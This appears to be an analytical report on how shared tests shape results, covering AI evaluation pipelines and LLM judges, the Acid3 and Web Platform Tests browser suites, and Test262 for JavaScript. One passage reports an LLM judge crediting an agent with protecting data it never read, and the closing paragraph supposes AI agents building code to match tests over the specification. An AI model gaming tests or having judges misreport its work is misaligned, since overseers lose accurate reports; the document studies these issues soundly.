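In five of the six rows, the two pipelines' shares of fully correct and safe runs are within five points of each other. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, which had 35 such runs out of 60 in one pipeline and 21 in the other, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Model B met the highest share of safety criteria in both pipelines and on both sets of scenarios, so its lead on safety looks robust. The ranking on correctness looks less robust, because on Korea's scenarios Model B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's pipeline, while Model A met the most in Korea's.

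A counting rule may explain much of the largest gap in correctness. Singapore's pipeline stopped eight of Model C's 60 runs on the Korean scenarios at the step limit, while Korea's stopped none. The institutes left stopped runs out of the scores, which removed 48 of the 400 correctness criteria from Model C's score in Singapore. Counting all 48 as failures would lower that score from 89.7% (316 of 352) to 79.0% (316 of 400) and shrink the gap to the Korean result from 15.5 points to 4.8. The same worst-case correction would give Model B 86.5% and Model A 81.3%, so a different model would still score highest in each pipeline. A fixture could settle the counting rule by including an unfinished run and specifying how to count it.

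The judge did far better than those of the year before. People checked a 10% sample and agreed with the judge on 405 of 408 criteria in Singapore's runs (99.3%) and 390 of 408 in Korea's (95.6%). Baek and colleagues had broken each task into narrow yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any email disclosed an API key, rather than asking more loosely about "sensitive information". Agreement on whole runs in Singapore was lower, at 91.7%, because a run has about 11 criteria and a dispute over any one of them counts as a disagreement on the run. The whole-run figure is the fairer comparison with the 2025 exercise, where each run received one verdict. It is still a large improvement, although the tasks, judges and languages also changed.

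Because both institutes used the same judge, comparing their scores could not expose the judge's mistakes. In one run, an agent had to summarize a set of software issues and remove the sensitive data, but it read only the titles. The judge credited it with protecting the data, while the human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent had never encountered the data.

### Comparable scoring, flexible generation

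In July 2026 the Network, by then renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance for third-party evaluators. It treats scoring replies separately from generating them. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders, but how far to standardize prompts and settings depends on the purpose. Evaluators should hold a prompt constant if they want to compare how models respond to it, but adapt it to each model if they want to know what each can do.

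In the pilot, this would require a common parser on GSM8K and permit different prompts on SQuAD 2.0, as long as each team stated its aim. Tuning a prompt on the questions used for the final score would inflate that score, so the Network advises evaluators to split the questions. As a starting point, it suggests two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the reported result.

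Scoring and generation are not entirely separate. In the pilot, a limit on reply length, which is a generation setting, led to marks that the teams regarded as wrong. An evaluator who compares option probabilities instead of parsing a written reply changes both generation and scoring.

The Network also provides no way to check that two evaluators score alike. It recommends using established software such as Inspect and Moonshot, and validating LLM judges against human marks on a representative sample. Two teams could follow both recommendations and still use parsers that give different results. The guidance mainly covers capability tests. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave, which make up much of safety evaluation.

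For agents, the Network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, among other works. NIST, the US standards agency, released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary practices for developers, deployers and outside evaluators. The draft has a section on analysing and reporting results, whereas the Network does not address interpretation. Because the Network built on NIST's draft, agreement between them should not count as two independent opinions.

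The Network still cited 800-2 as a draft in July, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. NIST has meanwhile turned to another kind of evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, asks for comments on a separate draft, SP 2400-801, until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, gives the responsible centre's current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

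### Checking against the developer's score

The Network also advises evaluators to check that their early results broadly match the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations, and to investigate substantial discrepancies. Without this check, an evaluator who sees only a total score may not notice if a hosting service runs a compressed version of the model or wraps prompts in the wrong template. The check would probably have caught the very low TriviaQA score that lm-eval's users got with the Transformers library.

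It would catch little else at the size the Network suggests. Evaluators are to run it on the exploratory items, and there may be only two to five of them. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly when it runs properly and 70% when it is degraded. On five questions, it would get at least four right 92% of the time when running properly, but also 53% of the time when degraded. A larger sample would distinguish the two cases more reliably.

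A larger sample would also increase the developer's influence on evaluators' results, because evaluators look harder for faults in their tests when their score is far from the developer's. Suppose a developer reports 90% and a sound independent test would give 84%. An evaluator whose parser wrongly adds six points gets 90% and checks no further. Another, with no bug, gets 84% and starts examining prompts, length limits and parsing rules, and some changes to these will raise the score for defensible reasons. Neither intends to favour the developer, but both may end up near 90%, and a reader will take this for independent confirmation.

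Singapore's correction in the pilot carried a milder form of this risk. None of the institutes had built the model, whereas a developer has a stake in the result and may have tuned its prompts to the benchmark. The institutes also compared their results with each other and corrected the score after reading transcripts that showed what had gone wrong.

The Network also advises evaluators to record every change and its effect on the results, and to keep the items used for the final score separate from those used for tuning. This offers some protection, but a setting changed to match the developer's results on the tuning items carries over into the final run. An evaluator could limit the damage by publishing the first result beside the corrected one and accepting only corrections that a transcript or serving log supports. Fixtures would also help, because they let an evaluator test the parser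 against stored replies without knowing the developer's score.

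## Web Platform Tests: from engineering tool to entry requirement

Browser makers faced inconsistent implementations long before AI evaluators did. Every browser contains an engine, the software that turns a page's code into what the user sees. Sender (2024) recalls in *WPT* that around 2010 engines disagreed so often that web developers had to write several versions of the same code. Browser makers have since used two very different shared tests. Acid3 was a single page that gave each browser a public score out of 100. Web Platform Tests (WPT) is a conformance suite of about two million small checks that engineers run every day.

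### Acid3

Ian Hickson wrote Acid3, and the Web Standards Project, a grassroots coalition, published it on 3 March 2008. The page ran 100 short scripts that each returned pass or fail. According to *Acid3* (van Kesteren, 2008), each script had to be based on a specification that dated from 2004 or earlier and had reached a late stage of approval. Hickson compiled 84 of the scripts and asked the public for the other 16.

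The Web Standards Project's *Acid3 Browser Test* lists 19 specifications that the test page drew on. The test emphasized JavaScript and the DOM, the interface through which a script reads and changes a page. Other subtests covered downloadable fonts, the rules that select elements for styling, and SVG, a vector graphics format with its own animations and fonts. To pass fully, a browser had to score 100, render the finished page to match a reference image exactly, and run the page's animation smoothly.

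The teams behind Opera and Apple's Safari engine, WebKit, raced publicly for a perfect score. The WebKit team blogged about its progress a few points at a time. WebKit's *Scenes from an Acid Test* (2008) describes reaching 99 by turning on SVG animation code that was already in the engine but off by default. On 26 March, 23 days after the launch, both teams announced 100 out of 100. According to the Web Standards Project, Hickson had not expected any browser to pass before August. Opera had used an internal build, which it released two days later. Opera's *Public Acid3 Build* advised against using that build for regular browsing because it lacked some security features. WebKit met the smoothness condition that autumn, and its *Full Pass of Acid3* announced the first complete pass.

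Two errors in Acid3 also came to light because rival browser teams were studying it closely. WebKit's score rose to 93 without any change to its code, because Hickson changed the result Acid3 required from a method called click(). No specification covered the details, all browsers already handled them the same way, and the original requirement would have broken some existing websites. Later the WebKit team found that a browser could pass one subtest only by violating the SVG standard. Hickson fixed the subtest a few hours before WebKit reached 100.

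### Narrow fixes and a frozen specification

Eric Meyer, who had written test suites for CSS, the language that styles web pages, argued in *Acid Redux* (2008) that Acid3 mixed obscure parts of many specifications and so was not a useful test of any of them. Meyer suggested that WebKit had implemented only the parts of SVG animation that Acid3 needed, and that it passed about 2% of the dedicated tests for that feature. The WebKit version was still in development, and Meyer allowed that the release might do better. Meyer thought the web needed a thorough test suite for each specification, with harder combined tests added only once the basic ones existed.

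In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2008), Mike Shaver of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, complained that Hickson had deliberately looked for tests that failed in WebKit, Opera and Gecko (Firefox's engine) when choosing the subtests. Shaver would have chosen tests by how much the web would gain if every browser passed them. Mozilla had an interest in this argument because it was about to release Firefox 3 with a score below 100.

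Firefox later stalled at 97 because it didn't support SVG fonts, which were worth the last three points. Mozilla's Boris Zbarsky, quoted in *Mythbusting*, said that Opera and WebKit had implemented a small subset of SVG fonts, basically just enough to pass. Mozilla refused to do the same because the subset offered web developers nothing beyond the font support Firefox already had. Zbarsky was describing competitors, but later events support his assessment. The group responsible for SVG moved fonts out of the core standard, and in September 2011 Hickson and Håkon Wium Lie removed the SVG font tests from Acid3.

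Acid3's maintainers disabled every part of the test that covered features the standards groups might still change. *Acid3 2011 Update* (Van Kesteren, 2011) reproduces Hickson's explanation that standards groups wanted to simplify parts of the web that few sites used, and that he did not want them to limit themselves to changes that happened to fit Acid3. Some browsers' scores rose as a result, and Firefox 4 went from 97 to 100 without any new code. Although the specification in principle prevails over the test, a test that every browser maker had publicly competed to pass had become an obstacle to changing the specification.

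Gunther (2008), in *Acid3 receptions and misconceptions and do we have a winner?*, pointed out that Acid3 tested features developers badly wanted, including downloadable fonts, and that nobody had meant it to be the only measure of a browser. But the points Firefox lost were a poor guide to its quality, because they reflected a decision not to build a feature halfway.

### One repository for rival engines

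WPT grew out of the HTML tests of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's standards. Before that, the W3C's working groups kept separate tests, in different formats and on different systems. The groups had written many of these tests to prove that a specification had two implementations, and had not updated them since. SVG 1.1 had only 200 tests for the whole specification. Other groups' suites began to be added to the HTML tests in 2013, and the large CSS suite was added in 2017.

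Rival companies had practical reasons to cooperate. Opera had a small share of the market, so few developers tested their sites in it, and every difference between engines meant fewer websites worked in Opera. Browser engineers already wrote most of the conformance tests, so sharing them took less work than writing each one several times. By December 2024, Sender counted 56,552 tests containing 1.8 million subtests, the individual checks within a test file.

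The exchange is largely automatic. Suppose a Google engineer fixes a layout bug in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and adds a test for it to the copy of the shared suite in Chromium's source code. Chromium's *web-platform-tests* describes a two-way process that imports new tests into this copy and exports changes made there to the shared repository. Mozilla explains that it does the same for Firefox. Its software turns any local change to the tests into a proposed change to the shared repository, which is accepted if it passes automatic checks. The engineer's test therefore soon runs in Firefox, where it may fail.

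Mozilla stores the results it expects from Firefox in a separate directory, so an engineer can record a new failure without editing the test, and any later change in the result will stand out. A dashboard lists the tests that fail in Firefox but pass in Chrome and Safari, sorted by the part of the engine responsible. Anyone can comment on a proposed test, but Mozilla's changes need only pass automatic checks to be merged, so a rival's engineers may not examine a test closely until their own engine has failed it.

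Servers run the tests every couple of hours and post the results on a public site, wpt.fyi. When the companies planned this site in 2017, some feared repeating Acid3. If journalists ranked browsers by score, each company would have a reason to contribute many shallow tests, and only tests that its own browser already passed. Boaz Sender, whose firm Bocoup works on WPT, proposed measuring how far the browsers agree with each other instead of ranking them. Google liked the idea and paid Bocoup to run the tests and publish the results.

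### Disputes and unsettled behaviour

No company runs WPT, and its participants have no contract with one another. Contributors who want to change how the suite works or how the project is governed publish a request for comments and seek consensus. If they can't agree, the question goes to the Core Team, whose members join by invitation. The first eight members, in 2019, included people from Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and the W3C.

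Disagreements about what a browser should do belong with the group that maintains the relevant specification. Engineers often need tests for the code they are writing before that group has decided. Contributors put the word "tentative" in the file names of such tests, a kind of label that Acid3 lacked for click(). Other teams then know that no specification yet requires the behaviour, or even that the test contradicts one, so a failure does not necessarily mean that an engine is wrong.

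To keep failures easy to interpret, the web-platform-tests *General Test Guidelines* also advise against relying on unusual behaviour in any feature other than the one under test. They still encourage tests of edge cases and of interactions between features, as long as these are deliberate.

In a test suite for AI evaluators, a "tentative" label would suit the reply "Answer: C. bank", where "bank" is the text of option B. The suite could include the reply and the score that most harnesses give it, without implying that anyone had settled how to score it.

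### Interop

Since 2022, an annual project called Interop has chosen which of the two million subtests browser makers should prioritize. A group of about a dozen people from companies that make browsers or contribute to engines asks for proposals each autumn. Each company enters its votes and vetoes in a shared spreadsheet, and the group then agrees on a list for the coming year. A feature qualifies only if it has a reasonably stable standard and good tests. For 2026, the group received more than 150 proposals and combined 33 of them into 20 focus areas, according to Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026*.

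The results for 2025 are good evidence that a shared suite can make rival implementations more consistent. Firefox's score rose from 46 to 99 over the year. Chrome also finished on 99, and Microsoft's Edge and Apple's Safari finished on 98. The overall score, which counts only tests that all four browsers pass, rose from 25 to 95.

The overall score is the better measure of consistency. The four browsers' failures add up to about 6 points (1 + 1 + 2 + 2). The overall score would have been about 94 if no two browsers had failed the same test, and 98 if their failures had overlapped as much as possible. It was 95, so the browsers were mostly failing different tests, and a developer would run into more differences than any single browser's score suggests. Chrome and Edge also share an engine, so the four browsers represent only three independent implementations.

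Some of the rise was almost inevitable because the group chooses features that work badly across browsers, and a browser that lacks a feature fails nearly all of that feature's tests until its maker adds it. Much of the gain therefore came from adding missing features, and only part from removing differences between existing ones. Companies can also veto a topic, so the score covers only areas where all of them were willing to be measured.

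Mozilla noticed a more serious weakness in two focus areas, one of which lets developers attach one element of a page to another. A browser could score well in these areas and still behave differently from its rivals. Some behaviour had no tests, and some tests contradicted the specification, which usually happens when an engineer writes a test to match what one browser already does. To get a high score, a rival would then have had to copy that browser's errors. Mozilla raised the problems with the groups that maintain the specifications, which delayed the features in Firefox. The groups clarified the specifications and contributors improved the tests, but some corrections came too late for 2025, and Interop carried the affected features over to 2026.

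The check depended on a participant being willing to accept a delay, because a company that cared more about its score than about the standard could have copied the faulty expectation without reporting it.

### Apple's 90% threshold

For years Apple required every iPhone browser to use its WebKit engine. European law forced it to allow other engines in the EU, which it does on certain conditions. Apple's *Using alternative browser engines in the European Union* requires an engine to pass 90% of WPT and 80% of Test262, the JavaScript test suite. The engine must meet both thresholds even when just-in-time compilation, which speeds up JavaScript, is unavailable. Apple says the thresholds ensure "a baseline of web functionality", and it has separate rules for security and privacy. Apple's *Using alternative browser engines in Japan* sets the same percentages.

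Apple defines the first percentage with some care:

WPT rate = subtests the engine passes / highest number of subtests executed by any browser on the front page of wpt.fyi

Apple's choice of denominator avoids a problem that L. David Baron of Mozilla raised on a W3C mailing list in 2011, when he argued against publishing pass percentages at all, partly because fixing a bug can lower them. Suppose an engine passes 9 of the 10 subtests it can run, or 90%. A missing function causes the tenth to fail and prevents ten more from starting. After developers add the function, the tenth subtest passes, and so do four of the ten new ones. The engine now passes 14 of 20, so its rate has fallen to 70% even though the engine has improved. Under Apple's rule, the denominator would have been 20 from the start because another browser ran all 20 subtests, and the rate would have risen from 45% to 70%.

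Apple's definition leaves two other problems. Every subtest has the same weight, whatever it tests, and the denominator grows whenever somebody adds tests to the suite.

### Ladybird crosses the line

Ladybird is a browser with an entirely new engine, funded by a non-profit through donations and sponsorship. Ladybird (2024) reported that Shaver, the critic of Acid3, had joined its board that year and that the engine passed 1,565,597 subtests. By February 2025 the total was 1,773,799. The project's progress chart marked Apple's 90% requirement with a dashed line, and Ladybird (2025) called that threshold "our next target".

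Ladybird crossed the threshold in October 2025. Ladybird (2025) reported 111,431 new passes that month, for a total of 1,964,649. The browser had gained only 8,106 in August. Ladybird attributed most of October's increase to the 100,751 subtests added to the suite, mainly through an update to the tests for WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers run compiled programs.

Would it have reached 90% without the new tests? Let *P* be its passes at the end of October, *r* its rate, *A* the number of subtests added and *a* the number of those that it passed. The denominator was *P*/*r*, so the rate without the addition would have been

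*r*′ = (*P* − *a*) / (*P*/*r* − *A*)

Ladybird's report gives *P* and *A*, but *a* and *r* need assumptions. Ladybird probably passed nearly all the new subtests. Subtracting them from the month's gain leaves 10,680, which is an ordinary month's progress: Ladybird had gained 13,405 in September. For *r*, the report says only that the rate was over 90%. Assume that it was exactly 90%, that Ladybird passed every new subtest, and that the denominator grew by exactly the number added. Then

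*r*′ = (1,964,649 − 100,751) / (2,182,943 − 100,751) = 1,863,898 / 2,082,192 ≈ 89.5%

On these assumptions, Ladybird would have been about 10,000 passes short of the threshold. Ladybird reported gaining 7,497 passes in November, so it would probably have reached the threshold in December instead.

If *r*, the month-end rate, was above roughly 90.5%, Ladybird would have crossed 90% in October even without the WebAssembly tests. The timing of the announcement gives some reason to think it would have. Ladybird's founder, Andreas Kling, announced the crossing on 5 October, according to *ladybird passing 90 percent web platform tests*. Participants in an online discussion credited new support for a CSS feature, and one cited a change that had added about 6,400 passes. If these passes alone took Ladybird from its September total of 1,853,367 to exactly 90%, and the WebAssembly tests arrived later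 in the month, the denominator before their addition would have been about 2,066,000. Ladybird's month-end rate without them would then have been 90.2%. However, Ladybird's newsletter contradicts this version, since it links the crossing to the enlarged suite.

Both estimates are within half a point of the threshold, so the addition changed the date by a couple of months at most. An engine near the threshold loses much more from new tests it fails than it gains from new tests it passes. If Ladybird had been at 90% and had failed all of a similar batch of new tests, its rate would have dropped to about 86%, and at its usual pace it would have needed most of a year to recover.

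Apple contributes to the suite and owns WebKit, the engine that newcomers would compete with. It could in principle add a large batch of tests that WebKit passes and a newcomer's engine fails. Nothing suggests that Apple or anyone else has done this, and other contributors would see the tests being added. But the people who wrote WPT's informal rules did not expect a pass rate to decide who may enter a market.

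### A tool used as a metric

The strongest warning came from jgraham, a commenter in a Hacker News discussion of Ladybird's announcement, who advised against using the WPT pass rate as a metric for anything. The username and the commenter's stated long involvement with WPT suggest that this was James Graham, a Mozilla engineer who wrote the suite's main testing library and belonged to the first Core Team.

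According to jgraham, WPT's maintainers chose to make a useful engineering tool, even where this made the suite a worse metric. They made contributing easy so that nobody would hold back a useful test, and they made no real attempt to balance the suite across web features. A surprisingly large share of the subtests concern character encodings, the rules for turning stored bytes into letters, because a script can generate a test for each character in a table. The number of these tests has little to do with how hard encodings are for a browser maker.

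Encoding tests can have a large effect on an engine's pass rate. If they made up half the suite, an engine that passed all of them would reach 90% by passing only 80% of the rest. According to a reply to jgraham, Ladybird's monthly updates also show a count without the encoding tests, because those tests distort the total so much.

Servo, another independent engine, publishes a second figure that limits this distortion. In Servo's *WPT Pass Rates*, each test file counts for at most one point, however many subtests it contains. For *T* files, where the engine passes *p*ᵢ of the *n*ᵢ subtests in file *i*,

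score = (1/*T*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ

A test suite might contain one encoding file with 9,000 subtests, all of which pass, and 100 layout files with ten subtests each, half of which pass. The engine passes 9,500 of 10,000 subtests, or 95%, but its score by file is 51 out of 101, or 50.5%. The score by file is closer to what a user would notice, but it is still arbitrary because it depends on how authors divided their tests into files. Anyone could change it by splitting one file into ten.

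The tests don't need weights when engineers use the suite as a tool. Servo (2023) describes going from a specification to its sections, then to individual tests and subtests, to decide what to work on next. An engineer doing this wants to know which tests fail, so thousands of passing encoding tests do no harm. Those passing tests start to matter when someone adds up the passes and compares the total with a threshold.

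There is still a serious case for Apple's threshold. Apple competes with every engine it admits, so it has an obvious motive to find applicants inadequate. A published number makes that harder, because applicants can measure their own rate before they apply, outsiders can check the result, and the tests come from several rival companies. Since an engine may fail 10% of the tests, its makers also have some freedom to omit features they consider harmful or useless, as Mozilla did with SVG fonts. One person in the same discussion said that no other good metric exists, and another thought it reasonable for Apple to ask for proof that a browser is serious before giving an outside engine access to sensitive parts of the system. A third replied that this would justify security requirements but not a minimum level of features.

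Jgraham's preferred alternative, a subset such as Interop's, would remove much of the imbalance. But Interop changes its subset every year and, as jgraham acknowledged, designs it for engines that people can already use for general browsing. An entry requirement for new engines would need its own list of tests, with agreed weights and a fixed version that applicants could prepare for. Each engine's makers would have an interest in how the weights were chosen. Counting every subtest equally would avoid a dispute over weights, but it would give the most weight to features whose tests are easiest to generate.

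The threshold probably works as a rough screen, because an engine can't pass nearly two million subtests without implementing much of the web. It is a weaker guide to whether a browser is ready for users. Ladybird released its first alpha version on 23 November 2026, more than a year after it passed 90%. *Ladybird is now in alpha* (Kling, 2026) warned that some websites would not work, that the browser would sometimes crash, and that the project made no promises about security. Willison tried it the same day and found that most sites worked (*Ladybird's first alpha release*, 2026). The alpha runs only on macOS and Linux, so Ladybird has not yet used its pass rate to enter the market for which Apple set the threshold.

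## Test262 and the JavaScript specification

Apple's rule for iPhone browsers also requires an engine to pass 80% of Test262, the conformance suite for JavaScript. Browsers run JavaScript in a dedicated engine, such as V8 in Chrome, SpiderMonkey in Firefox and JavaScriptCore in Safari. Other JavaScript engines run on servers and in small devices. All of them implement ECMA-262, a specification that a committee called TC39 maintains for the standards body Ecma International. JavaScript's official name is ECMAScript.

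ECMA-262 defines much of JavaScript in numbered steps, almost like a program. *Automated Conformance Testing for JavaScript Engines via Deep Compiler Fuzzing* (Ye, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the steps for substr, a function that returns the piece of a string with a given start position and length. If the length is "undefined", JavaScript's value for something missing, the piece runs to the end of the string. Anyone unsure about this case can follow the steps to a single answer. A test suite should be unlikely to replace a specification this exact, so JavaScript is a useful baseline.

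### From company suites to a condition for new features

According to *ECMAScript* (Vepsäläinen, 2023), TC39 members wrote a small test for each unclear point while drafting the first edition of the specification in 1997, and ran it on the existing engines. If the engines differed, the members had to agree on one behaviour.

By 2010 Microsoft had its own test suite, ES5conform, and Google had Sputnik. In *Announcing TC39 ECMAScript Test Suite Project* that June, Wirfs-Brock, who worked at Microsoft and was the project's first editor, invited TC39's members to combine the two into one official suite. Someone asked whether it would resemble the Acid tests. Wirfs-Brock thought a percentage score was inevitable but doubted it would mean much, because one bug can cause many tests to fail while a serious one causes only a few failures.

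A year later the suite had over 10,000 tests, more than 5,000 each from Microsoft and Google, as InfoQ's *Test 262* (2011) reported. Ecma International's *ECMA TR/104* counted over 23,700 test files in September 2016, and TC39's *Test262* counted over 50,000 in May 2025. TC39 still considers the coverage incomplete and warns that the suite may contain errors.

Each test is a short JavaScript program. According to TC39's *Interpreting Test262 Tests*, a test normally passes if it finishes without an uncaught error, though some pass only if they throw a particular error. An older version of TC39's *Test262 Authoring Guidelines* had test authors quote the specification clause they were testing. TC39 rejects any test that would forbid an extension the specification allows.

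Test262 has formal power because TC39 requires implementations of a new feature to pass its tests before the feature can enter the specification. *Two interoperable implementations rule* (Stachowiak, 2008) proposed requiring two working implementations for every future edition, so that changes would not break existing websites. By 2014, TC39 required two compatible implementations that passed Test262's tests for the feature (TC39, 2014). In the current process, as TC39 describes it, contributors write the tests at stage 2.7, when the wording is complete. At stage 3, the committee recommends the feature to engine developers. At stage 4, after two implementations have passed the tests, the feature is ready to enter the specification.

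Bocoup's *test262 helps advance javascript proposals to standardization* explains that a feature needs implementations to advance, but engine teams often hesitate to go first. Writing the tests early helps with this problem, but it also means that existing engines usually fail a new test, which makes errors in the test hard to spot. TC39 suggests that authors try their tests on engine262, an engine designed to be easy to modify.

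Established engines do not have to pass every test. *Exposing Bugs in JavaScript Engines through Test Transplantation and Differential Testing* (Lima, Silva and colleagues, 2020) found that the most popular engines regularly failed 5% to 15% of Test262, and attributed this to how quickly the specification changes.

### A test that every browser failed

The assignment `o[p] = f()` runs the function f and stores its result in the object o under the name p. If p is not yet a valid name, the engine has to convert it, which can run code that the programmer wrote. The specification required engines to convert p before running f. Test262 had a test for this order, and no browser engine passed it.

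Suppose converting p prints "name" and running f prints "value". The specification required the output "name, value", but browsers printed "value, name". If the conversion threw an error, f should never have run, but in browsers it had already run and might have sent a message or changed data.

After contributors added tests in this area, TC39 heard that Mozilla's source code had departed from the specification as early as 1998. A developer's comment in Mozilla's *Compound assignment calls ToPropertyKey before RequireObjectCoercible* explains why neither the engine nor the specification had changed. Following the specification's exact steps would have made the engine's internal code larger and its error messages worse. Changing the specification would have meant reworking one of its basic concepts, and some people preferred to keep strict left-to-right order.

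The discussion that settled the matter began with TC39's issue 3295, *Reality and spec differ on property key resolution timing*. One participant objected that an exception to left-to-right order would make the language harder to learn, and doubted that any website would break if browsers fixed their engines. Another said that non-browser engines already seemed to follow the specification. A SpiderMonkey developer replied that the browsers' order lets an engine treat the assignment as a single operation, which is probably a little faster, and leaned towards changing the specification. A V8 developer agreed.

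TC39's normative pull request 3307 then changed the specification so that the name stays unconverted until after f has run. A participant asked whether this would invalidate the existing test, and the author confirmed that it would. Contributors rewrote the test and added others for related cases before TC39 merged the change in 2024. Mozilla later updated Firefox to match the rest of the revised wording.

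The engines' behaviour therefore took precedence over the specification, and the specification over the test. But in the same discussion, the V8 developer accepted that V8's handling of a related expression, `o[p] += f()`, was a bug that V8 should fix. By contrast, the browsers' shared behaviour on plain assignment had been stable for years, so websites might have come to rely on it.

### Errors in Test262

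A test's author can also misread the specification. In *A Trusted Mechanised JavaScript Specification* (2014), Bodin, Charguéraud and colleagues presented a way to check the suite against something stricter than a human reader. They translated the core of the specification into JSCert, a set of formal rules for the proof-checking program Coq. Each line of the original steps became one or two rules, so readers could compare the two side by side. They also developed an interpreter, JSRef, and proved that JSCert allows any result JSRef returns.

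JSRef passed 1,796 of the 2,782 tests for the core language, or about 65%. The other 986 failed because of the parser or because they used features the project had not formalized, so these failures were not evidence against the tests. When a test failed unexpectedly, the fault had to lie in the translation, the specification or the test, because JSRef provably matched JSCert. Bodin and colleagues corrected their own errors and reported bugs in every browser they examined, in the ECMA standards and in Test262. Errors in the 986 tests that JSRef did not pass could easily have gone unnoticed.

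Bocoup, the firm that also works on Web Platform Tests, later ran the suite in SpiderMonkey, V8 and JavaScriptCore. Its *test262 inside out* reports that this mostly found bugs in the tests, the most common being unnecessary flags, but also found parts of the specification that had no tests.

### Comparing engines with each other

Zhao and colleagues recommend checking a metric by running independent implementations on the same input and comparing the results, a method called differential testing. Ye and colleagues built COMFORT, a tool that does this for JavaScript. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 140,000 published programs to write new ones. COMFORT also extracts rules from ECMA-262 and uses them to choose awkward inputs, such as an undefined length for substr. It ran about 250,000 programs on ten engines and took a majority vote on each result.

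One program tried to extract the end of the string "Name: Albert" by starting after the label and leaving the length undefined. The Rhino engine returned an empty string, but the specification requires "Albert". No test in Test262 caught this. Its maintainers have since accepted 21 of COMFORT's tests, 16 of which came from inputs chosen with the help of the specification.

The vote identifies the engine that differs from the rest, but that engine may be right. A slide in Gardner's *JSCert Certifying JavaScript* gives an example from a loop over an object's properties. If a program deletes one property during the loop, a hidden property of the same name may become accessible, and Gardner reads the specification to mean that the loop should skip it. Firefox and Internet Explorer skipped it, while Chrome, Safari and Opera did not. A vote would have flagged the two browsers that Gardner marked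 as correct. Gardner's verdict is open to argument, because Bodin and colleagues considered the specification's account of this loop broken.

Voting works well only if engines make their mistakes independently. Suppose five engines each get 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

Σₖ₌₃⁵ C(5, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0012

or about once in 860 questions. But suppose that on 2% of the questions at least three engines share an error, perhaps because their developers misread the same sentence or copied a competitor. The majority is then wrong at least once in 50 questions. This is a common-mode failure, and adding more engines with the same error makes the vote look more convincing. If every engine shares the error, a vote finds nothing to investigate. Comparing only browsers would never have revealed the dispute over `o[p] =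 f()`.

Lima and colleagues note that engines can also differ legitimately, because ECMA-262 deliberately leaves some behaviour to each engine, so a person has to inspect every difference before calling it a bug. In *Systematic Generation of Conformance Tests for JavaScript*, Loring and Kinder (2021) used a vote among implementations because their generated tests came with no known correct answers, but they also needed people to step in when two or more implementations diverged. The same limitation applied when HELM and the original MMLU code agreed with each other and differed from lm-eval, which was in effect a two-to-one vote.

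### The specification as one more implementation

*JEST* (Park, An and colleagues, 2021) added the specification to the comparison. Its method, N+1-version differential testing, compares N engines with one extra version, ECMA-262. An earlier tool converts the specification's steps into a program that can run JavaScript. JEST generates short test programs, runs them on this version of the specification, adds checks for the results, and then runs the tests on the engines. If a test fails on one or two of the four engines, JEST reports a possible engine bug, and if it fails on three or four, a possible specification bug.

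For example, a question mark before an operation in ECMA-262 means that any error the operation produces must stop the surrounding steps. TC39 left it out of two steps for the `==` comparison, and the mistake stayed in the specification for 1,793 days. Under the specification as written, comparing 42 with an object whose conversion to a number fails would give "false" and ignore the error. The engines all reported the error, as TC39 had presumably intended.

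JEST also estimates which step is at fault. For each step it computes

score = *n*_ef − *n*_ep / (*n*_ep + *n*_np + 1)

where *n*_ef is the number of failing tests that execute the step, *n*_ep the number of passing tests that execute it, and *n*_np the number of passing tests that do not. Suppose 3 tests fail and 96 pass. A step that only the failing tests execute scores 3, while a step that all 99 execute scores 3 − 96/97, or about 2.01. Park and colleagues group the steps into algorithms, and the faulty algorithm ranked third on average.

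| | COMFORT | JEST |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the test programs | A language model, with some inputs based on ECMA-262 | The grammar and steps of ECMA-262 |
| Expected result | The engines' majority result | The result of running the specification |
| Engines | V8, SpiderMonkey, JavaScriptCore, ChakraCore, Rhino, Nashorn, Hermes, JerryScript, QuickJS, GraalJS | V8, GraalJS, QuickJS, Moddable XS |
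| Bugs in engines | 158 reported, 129 confirmed, 115 fixed | 44 |
| Bugs in the specification | Not part of the design | 27 |

Of the 44 engine bugs JEST found, 38 appeared in a single engine and 6 in two. All 27 specification bugs made at least three engines fail. This split partly reflects the method, which uses the number of failures to decide where to look for the bug, although Park and colleagues then checked each case by hand. TC39 already knew about 26 of the 27 and had corrected them in its next draft. JEST is therefore good evidence that the method can find real errors in a specification, but weaker evidence that it finds many new ones.

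Both of V8's bugs came from following the specification exactly. For a simple class, the published steps put three properties in the order length, prototype, name. V8 used that order, while the other three engines used length, name, prototype. A majority vote among the four engines would have marked V8 as wrong, although it was the only one that followed the published specification. TC39 had already recognized the order as an error in the specification, and V8's developers changed their engine after Park and colleagues reported the bug.

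JEST has a blind spot of its own. If the specification contains a mistake and every engine reproduces it, all the versions agree.

### Has Test262 become the specification?

An engine's behaviour can show whether its developers followed the test suite or the specification only where the two differ. Developers who work from the suite will leave out anything the specification requires but no test checks. When a test contradicts the specification, they will build what the test expects and ship the error. Another sign is that they will open the test before the specification when they need to know how a feature should behave. Programs that AI agents write from a test suite can show all three signs from the start.

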